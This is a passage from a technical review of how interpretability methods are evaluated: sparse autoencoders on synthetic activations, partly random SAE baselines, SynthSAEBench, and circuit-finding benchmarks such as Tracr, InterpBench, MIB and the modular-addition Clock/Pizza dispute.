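Korznikov and colleagues built a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They drew the feature directions at random and activated features independently, with an average of 20 active per input. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, because features in language models also seem to vary widely in frequency. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per input, which matched the true number of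 features and the average number active.

The experiment compared TopK with three other architectures. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone and then from progressively larger sets, which pushes common features into the early latents.

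With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any latent. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

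These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. In this distribution, the most frequent 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 7–9% account for 50–60%. TopK therefore looks much better than its headline percentage if the goal is to explain a typical activation, but no better if the goal is to find something rare, as it often is for safety researchers.

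### Whether the problem is too hard

Compressed sensing gives a rough estimate of how hard feature extraction is. Recovering k active features out of n takes roughly k log(n/k) dimensions, even when the feature directions are already known.

| Data | Features (n) | Active (k) | k ln(n/k) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 |
| SynthSAEBench, synthetic | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |
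| Korznikov and colleagues, SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 latents | 160 | 981 | 2,304 |

The formula leaves out a constant factor, and the last row uses the number of latents because the number of features is unknown. Still, the synthetic test from Korznikov and colleagues has much less spare capacity than the other two. Its ratio of latents to dimensions matches that of language-model SAEs, but it has more active features in the space.

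Encoding is also difficult. Twenty random directions in 100 dimensions produce interference with a typical size of nearly 0.5 in any one reading. If an encoder took the dot product with each true direction, roughly 50 of the inactive features would give readings above 1, about the strength of a typical active feature. An SAE with this kind of encoder could not reliably identify which features are active.

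Yet TopK found almost all the directions when their frequencies were equal. Learning a direction differs from detecting a feature on one input because errors on individual inputs can average out over a large training set. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information and that ordinary training could extract it, so an impossible task can't explain why the other architectures failed on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

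### Partly random SAEs on language models

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where recovery is impossible to measure. They wanted to know whether the standard scores could distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with a random component. There were three handicapped versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
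- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to detect a property of a text, such as its language; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

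| Version | Explained variance (Gemma / Llama) | Probing (Gemma / Llama) | Causal editing (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.49 |

Latents from the soft-frozen version were also about as easy to describe in words as those from the fully trained SAE, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

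The paper's summary overstates this by saying that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every score, and the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three training runs each.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If w is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8w + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Training can therefore move every latent a long way towards a feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest such similarity to about 0.31. With this tighter limit, explained variance on Gemma fell to 0.69, but probing and causal editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. The main conclusion still holds, because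 scores that depend so little on the directions can't be good evidence that the directions are right.

Partly frozen TopK SAEs also scored well on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup. This inference is weaker, because they had just shown that the same scores are insensitive to whether an SAE has learned its features. The experiment therefore can't show whether TopK recovers more features than other architectures in Gemma.

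### Tasks on which the learned directions matter

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that SAEs lagged behind simpler methods both at steering a model towards a topic and at detecting a topic in its activations. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the steering result. It reports that SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, if researchers select and label the latents properly. This is evidence that some latents are useful for control, but it doesn't show how well an SAE with random directions would have done.

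*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. It tests how well each matches mathematical statements across formal proof languages, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. When rarely active latents were given more weight, the SAE beat the raw activations on most comparisons, but the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task. So the learned directions carry information that random ones lack, and some tasks can reveal it. Without the weighting, though, the SAE did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

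Random dictionaries are also a useful baseline for reproducibility. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the decoders of SAEs trained from different random starting points. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

### SynthSAEBench

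Most synthetic tests are specific to one paper, which makes their results hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a shared benchmark with correlated features, hierarchical features and superposition. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, and an average of 34 features are active at once.

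The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features. In principle, an SAE could still score perfectly by tracking the 4,096 most frequent features exactly and ignoring the rest, but hedging gives it a lower reconstruction error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures and found several patterns that researchers had already seen with language models:

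- Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- Ordinary classifiers trained on the activations detect features better than SAE latents do.

On the last of these, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The corresponding language-model study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In the synthetic test, noisy labels and nonlinear features can't be the cause of the SAEs' lower scores. Some gap is to be expected, though, because the classifiers learn from labelled examples and the SAEs don't.

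The benchmark also revealed a problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs. Their encoder repeatedly picks the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. These SAEs reconstructed activations best but learned poor latents, as they do on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because their flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the remaining error. Finding this required a known list of features and control over how much they overlap, neither of which is available in a language model.

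SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns that were known before it was built, which is some evidence that it is realistic, but only limited evidence because the patterns were not new predictions. Its rankings can also depend on how researchers train and score the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the benchmark, with different training settings and a different recovery score. When k was 20, TopK came first with an average best-match similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31.

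Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that an SAE that fails on SynthSAEBench has little hope on a language model. This is plausible for absorption, which needs only a hierarchy and a reward for sparsity, but less secure for errors that depend on how much the features overlap. They estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma has far fewer features, the benchmark is harder than the real problem in this respect. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs fail even when the hypothesis is true, but in a language model the hypothesis could also be false.

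### Testing the benchmarks themselves

The metrics that researchers use to score SAEs on language models also need testing, and synthetic data can help. In May 2026, Chanin audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating SAEs. Part of the audit used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench to check whether those that recovered the true features better also scored better on synthetic versions of the metrics.

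Probing with one latent per feature ranked SAEs reasonably well. Its rank correlation with MCC was 0.70, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. But probing couldn't separate good SAEs from better ones. When the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other scores did badly. Targeted probe perturbation disables the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the model's information about other categories is unharmed. At its standard setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal trains a biased classifier, for example one that has seen only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers disable the latents for the irrelevant attribute. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 at the standard setting,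 but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test disabled 500 latents instead of 10, the correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

Tests on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. With 500 latents disabled, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores. Synthetic data can't show whether two other scores, one based on verbal descriptions and one on causal editing, are valid, because both need real language. Those are also two of the scores on which the soft-frozen SAEs did best.

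### Under-training that looks like superposition

The network that produces the activations can also mislead researchers. Bal's July 2026 audit began by repeating the 2022 experiments. One control had 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension and there was no reason for superposition. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at 95% sparsity, and 82% at 99% sparsity.

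Training for 8,000 steps removed the effect. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs contributes to the gradient a hundred times less often than one that is always active, so the network takes longer to learn it. Under-training produces more apparent superposition as sparsity increases, which is also what the theory predicts, so the mistake would have looked like a successful replication without a control for which the right answer was obvious.

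Bal then tested whether intervening on the recovered features had the expected effects. For each feature stored by the toy network with 8 dimensions, Bal took the latent with the most similar direction and checked whether it was active when the feature was present, whether switching it off removed the feature from the network's output, and whether forcing it on made the feature appear there.

The best SAE recovered all 22 stored features by the cosine criterion, but two of them never activated their matching latent. In both cases, the SAE had learned one latent for two features that the toy network stored in opposite directions. In the pair of features 1 and 8, for example, feature 1 gives the latent a positive value, but feature 8 gives it a negative one, which the ReLU sets to zero. The score counts both features as recovered because it ignores the sign of the cosine.

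Switching the latent off therefore has no effect on feature 8. But subtracting the latent's direction raises feature 8 in the output about 310 times as much as it changes the other features on average. A researcher could use this latent to steer feature 8, but would learn nothing about feature 8 by monitoring it.

The audit's abstract states that up to 77% of recovered features in a poorly chosen SAE were inactive in this way, but the counts don't support that. The figure refers to 17 of 22 matched pairs, most of which fell short of the cosine criterion, so they did not count as recovered. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, 3 of 18 recovered features had latents that were never active. The problem is real but much smaller than the abstract suggests. All the evidence about opposite pairs comes from two SAEs trained on one toy network.

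Keeping the sign of the cosine would expose the problem, and the recovery score used by Korznikov and colleagues keeps the sign. SynthSAEBench ignores it, but its directions are nearly at right angles, so it has no opposite pairs, an arrangement that the 2022 networks produced readily. An SAE can do well on random directions without being tested on the arrangements that training creates.

### Assumptions shared by the test and the method

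TopK reached 99.9% recovery on data whose features were linear, independent and equally frequent. Its width and number of active latents were also set to exactly the right values, which nobody knows for a language model.

The most basic assumption is that each feature has one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies what happens when a feature fills a space of several dimensions. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one direction at a time, with either sign. The SAE then needs 16 directions spaced around the circle to reconstruct every point to within 0.1, and 158 to reconstruct every point to within 0.01. An ordinary SAE needs about twice as many, because its latents can't be negative and each covers only half a line, so a single feature can look like a long list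 of separate ones.

If two latents can be active at once, two directions at right angles are enough to reconstruct the whole circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding more directions still lowers the L1 penalty. For a point halfway between the two directions, the penalty is √2 if the SAE uses both, but only 1 if it has a latent pointing straight at the point. Absorption happens for a similar reason. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative SAE replaces single directions with small groups of directions and limits how many groups can be active at once. In their experiments it reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, though it reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately.

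A benchmark made only of single directions can't detect this kind of splitting. Adding circles to the data would help, but the experimenter would also have to decide what the circles represent. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, each month had its own direction and the circle came from correlations between the months. Twelve latents would be correct in that case, but not for a feature that stores an angle.

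Experiments on synthetic activations have been most convincing when researchers used them to isolate one property and then measured that property in trained networks. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why some SAEs have many dead latents, which never activate on any input. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

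They suspected a large constant offset in the activations. If μ is the average activation and w is a latent's encoder direction, the latent's input before the ReLU is

w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative and large enough, no input can bring the total above zero. Such a latent is dead before training starts, and it gets no gradient that could change its direction. Write γ for the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. The predicted share of latents that start out dead for this reason is

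Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 almost no latents are dead, while at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold 3, the share is about 39%. TopK SAEs lose many more, because the latents that happen to align with the average win the competition on every input.

In synthetic data with a controlled offset, the share of dead latents rose with γ and closely followed the formula. Simon and colleagues then measured γ in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. Its rank correlation with the share of dead latents was 0.82 for deaths caused by the ReLU and 0.89 for deaths caused by TopK. This test didn't require knowing the networks' true features, because both quantities can be measured directly. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of latents that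 start out dead from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold 3, and from 83% to almost zero for the protein model ESM3.

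## Circuit-finding methods tested on networks with known mechanisms

Circuit-finding methods, like sparse autoencoders, need to be tested on systems whose workings are already known. Neuroscientists tried this kind of test on a computer chip before interpretability researchers tried it on neural networks.

### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running video games. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had earlier asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and Brown (2014) had taken up the question for neuroscience in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*.

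The "behaviours" were booting Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and found 1,565 whose loss made no difference and 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games from booting. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to only one or two games. These belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

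Other methods also found real patterns that said little about how the chip works:

- The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five examples in the paper had no direct role in setting it.
- Granger causality, which checks whether one signal's past helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
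- A method that summarises all the transistors with six signals recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. Neither explains how the chip carries out an instruction.

One objection is that brains differ from processors, since neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept this, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and is open to any experiment. Their reply is good for noise and access but weaker for organisation, because a method that relies on specialised regions could work better on a brain if brains are more modular than processors, which Jonas and Kording doubt but can't rule out.

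The choice of task is also open to criticism. Booting a game uses most of the chip at once, and the paper concedes that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuroscientists often can't isolate one operation in a brain, so the criticism applies to their field too. It applies less to language models, because researchers can choose prompts that differ in only one respect.

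Jonas and Kording knew the right answer but had no score for how close a method came to it, so they judged informally whether the results amounted to understanding. Circuit-finding tests are stricter because they reduce the answer to a list of parts and connections. The parts are usually attention heads or layers, but they can also be latents of a transcoder (a sparse replacement for a layer) or, in parameter decomposition, pieces of the weights.

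### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to get a known circuit is to write one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in a text, and its MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream, a shared list of numbers at each position, and adds its output to that stream.

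One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

1. At each position, set the variable is_x to 1 if the token is x, and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

Step 1 becomes an MLP layer, and steps 2 and 3 together become an attention head. The head gives selected positions a score of 100 and most others a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the selected positions share almost all the weight equally. Compiled models always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one also has two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the answer.

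| | Start marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, after the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer, after the second attention layer | none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model has six parts, counting the input, the output and the four layers. If each part can send information to every later one, there are 15 possible connections, or edges. A circuit-finding method should return four of them:

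- from the input to the first MLP layer, which needs to know the token;
- from the first MLP layer to the second attention layer, which averages is_x;
- from the input to the second attention layer, which needs to know the positions;
- from the second attention layer to the output.

Patching tests the edges by replacing a value with the one it takes on another input. On the input "a x c a", is_x is 0, 1, 0, 0. If we copy these values into the original run, its answers change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which confirms the second edge. Copying the outputs of the two idle layers changes nothing, as expected.

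But patching also misses an edge that matters. The two inputs have the same positions, so copying what the second attention layer reads from the input changes nothing either. If we set that information to zero, the layer spreads its attention evenly over all five positions and outputs 2/5 at every position. Even when the program is fully known, the circuit that a method finds depends on how the method removes edges.

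*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an early automated method for finding circuits. ACDC goes through the network, tries removing edges, and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. The paper reports that ACDC fully recovered the circuits of its toy models when it replaced activations with zeros.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, so there is no superposition. A method could succeed by exploiting this structure, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They add that some methods might fail on these models only because they rely on properties of real networks that compiled models lack.

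Training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions was meant to make the models more realistic. The fraction program still worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8. This model seems to have switched from storing each token's target position as a category to storing it as a number, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

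### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train a new transformer to follow a given circuit. They first assign each part of the compiled model to a part of the new network. Training then penalises three things:

- a difference between the two models' outputs after the same patch to corresponding parts;
- any change in the output after a patch to a part outside the circuit;
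- wrong answers on ordinary inputs.

InterpBench adds a second penalty to an earlier method. Without it, parts of the network outside the circuit also affected the output, so the circuit meant to serve as the correct answer was incomplete. The benchmark contains 85 networks based on compiled programs and one that follows a simplified circuit from a language model.

InterpBench networks have weights much closer to those of normally trained networks than compiled networks do. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of a network trained normally on the same task. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network. This is only modest evidence of realism, because two networks can have the same distribution of weights arranged completely differently.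 The InterpBench networks are also very small, and each performs a single task.

However, the correct circuit is less certain in these networks. Patching parts outside the circuit one at a time has almost no effect, as the training was designed to ensure. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all of these parts with their average values at once, the fraction network's outputs were never within 0.05 of the right answer, and only 84% were within 0.25, a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. They point out that replacing so many parts can push any network into states it doesn't normally reach. Alternatively, the parts outside the circuit may act as backups for one another. The training for later InterpBench networks patches many of these parts together to discourage this.

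### Scores on known circuits

ACDC is slow because it tests edges separately. Edge attribution patching estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (value on the other input − value on this input) × gradient

This is accurate if the output changes roughly linearly between the two values. A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between them. Subnetwork probing, a third approach, learns a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

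Most of these methods give each edge an importance score, and the usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC clearly beat ordinary edge attribution. If you picked one AUROC at random from each method's results, ACDC's would be higher 91% of the time. The figure was 74% against subnetwork probing on nodes and 56% against integrated gradients, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

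Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks matched the circuit perfectly. Such small gradients could put ordinary edge attribution at a disadvantage it wouldn't have elsewhere, so part of ACDC's lead may come from how they built the test.

Before InterpBench, researchers often scored methods against circuits that people had found by hand in language models. The most common choice was GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went home, and Tom gave a key to" with "Ann". Gupta and colleagues found that patching a part inside this circuit changed the answer on 2.8% of inputs on average, compared with 0.9% for a part outside it, but some parts outside had larger effects than some inside. Patching the first MLP layer changed the answer on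 99.9% of inputs, yet a method that found this layer would have scored lower, because the original study didn't examine it and the reference circuit leaves it out.

### Whether the ranking holds in language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran the same methods on an InterpBench-style network for IOI and on four language models. The language models have no known circuit, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour:

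f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures the model's preference for one answer over another, and "nothing" means that every part has been patched. A circuit that fully reproduces this preference has f = 1. The final score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of increasing size, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (lower is better) |
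|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution, learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
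| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The ranking only partly held. Excluding the random scores, the known-circuit column has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the Qwen column and about zero with the GPT-2 column. Integrated gradients over activations did well in all three columns. Information flow routes, which link two parts if one's output resembles the other's input, tied for sixth on the known circuit but did worse than random scores in 3 of 11 combinations of language model and task.

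Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it, had the oddest results. It was the best method on GPT-2 but the worst on the known circuit. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, or because it tests edges one at a time and so can misjudge edges that matter only in combination. Whatever the reason, the result casts some doubt on the view in *InterpBench* that a method that fails on its small networks won't give faithful results on large ones.

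Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring rather than the networks. The AUROC measures whether a method found the right edges, while the other score measures whether the chosen edges reproduce the behaviour when everything else takes values from another input. Methods that also use values from another input in their search have an advantage on the second score. This would explain why edge attribution with average values did slightly better than the standard version on the known circuit and much worse on GPT-2. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, notes that the choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods, and therefore reports several checks instead of one number.

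A benchmark can also test whether a model uses a proposed mechanism, but the result is hard to interpret for a language model. Mueller and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in how models add two-digit numbers. With the best method and layer, patching that variable had the predicted effect in 65% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma-2 2B. The method may have missed the variable, or the models may not add that way. The second explanation is plausible because Feucht and colleagues found evidence that Llama adds with circular representations.

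Later work has improved the scores without solving this problem. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on MIB, the most effective approaches combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a model to locate circuits in networks it hasn't seen, which required extending InterpBench to get enough examples. According to the paper, there was no known established way, as of August 2026, to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

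### Modular addition and the disputed answer

The remaining way to obtain a known circuit is to train a small network normally and work out what it learned. The weights then come from real training, although the task is far narrower than predicting text. The standard example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered small transformers trained on it.

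The networks place each number a on a circle, at (cos wa, sin wa). For addition modulo p, w is 2πk/p for some whole number k. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the networks then add the two angles using trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, which attention can provide.

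They found that similar networks with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, seem to do something else. These networks take the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Its direction identifies the sum, much as a topping's direction from the centre tells you which slice of a pizza it is on. This "Pizza" algorithm needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can compute because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The score for c becomes

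|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. With twelve hours and k = 1, the scores for the correct answer are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of k. In Zhong and colleagues' main example, accuracy was 33% when one circle was kept and 91% when three were.

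The evidence for two algorithms came from the networks' outputs. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 when the score for the correct answer depends only on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one type to the other. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular representations, so most belonged to neither type.

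Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. They re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and looked at groups of neurons that share a frequency. The input to such a neuron is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

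cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is the Pizza representation. As expected from this representation, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group in both networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

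Their analysis is good evidence that the first layer of neurons works similarly in both networks. The measured difference in the outputs remains, so the dispute is partly about how much two networks can differ and still use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks more abstractly: each group of neurons responds to numbers at a roughly regular spacing, such as every fourth one, and combining several spacings identifies the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as holding a majority vote among frequencies. These descriptions may well be compatible, but benchmark designers would have to choose one before they could mark a method's answer right or wrong. Researchers haven't settled on one, and in November 2026 *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026)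 still used distance irrelevance to check which algorithm its networks had learned.

The accuracy of a reconstruction is also weak evidence on its own about how a network works, because an idealised model can solve a task that the original network can't. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the shifts from networks trained on heavily mislabelled data and used them to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, while the original networks reached 0.40%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the right algorithm was already present in a rough form.

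The choice of analysis can change how interpretable a network's algorithm appears. Researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of using a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Reordering the numbers by exponent showed that the networks' representations used only a few frequencies and revealed the familiar addition algorithm.

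## Computation in superposition: a testbed that lacked its phenomenon

Circuits are harder to find when a network uses the same neurons for several functions at once. In 2025, researchers built a small network to test whether a new method could separate such functions. The method seemed to succeed, but a second team found that the network performed well because of an unintended feature of its design.

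### Storing features and computing with them

The 2022 model only stores features in superposition and returns them unchanged. Computation in superposition is more demanding because a layer must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions.

Elhage and colleagues studied a simple case, the absolute value. Computing it exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative:

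|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A layer of 40 neurons can therefore compute 20 absolute values exactly. Elhage and colleagues trained such a layer on 100 features of decreasing importance. Each neuron helped compute the absolute value of a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons handled several features when they were sparse, which caused some interference.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such sharing could go in theory. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m features, each either 0 or 1. The AND is 1 only if both features are 1. A single neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

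Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. To read the AND of a pair, you average the neurons that connect to both features. Suppose there are 2,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.1. An average pair then shares 20 neurons, which give these readings:

| Active features | Average reading for the pair |
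|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | 1 |
| One member and one unrelated feature | 0.1 |
| Two unrelated features | 0.01 |

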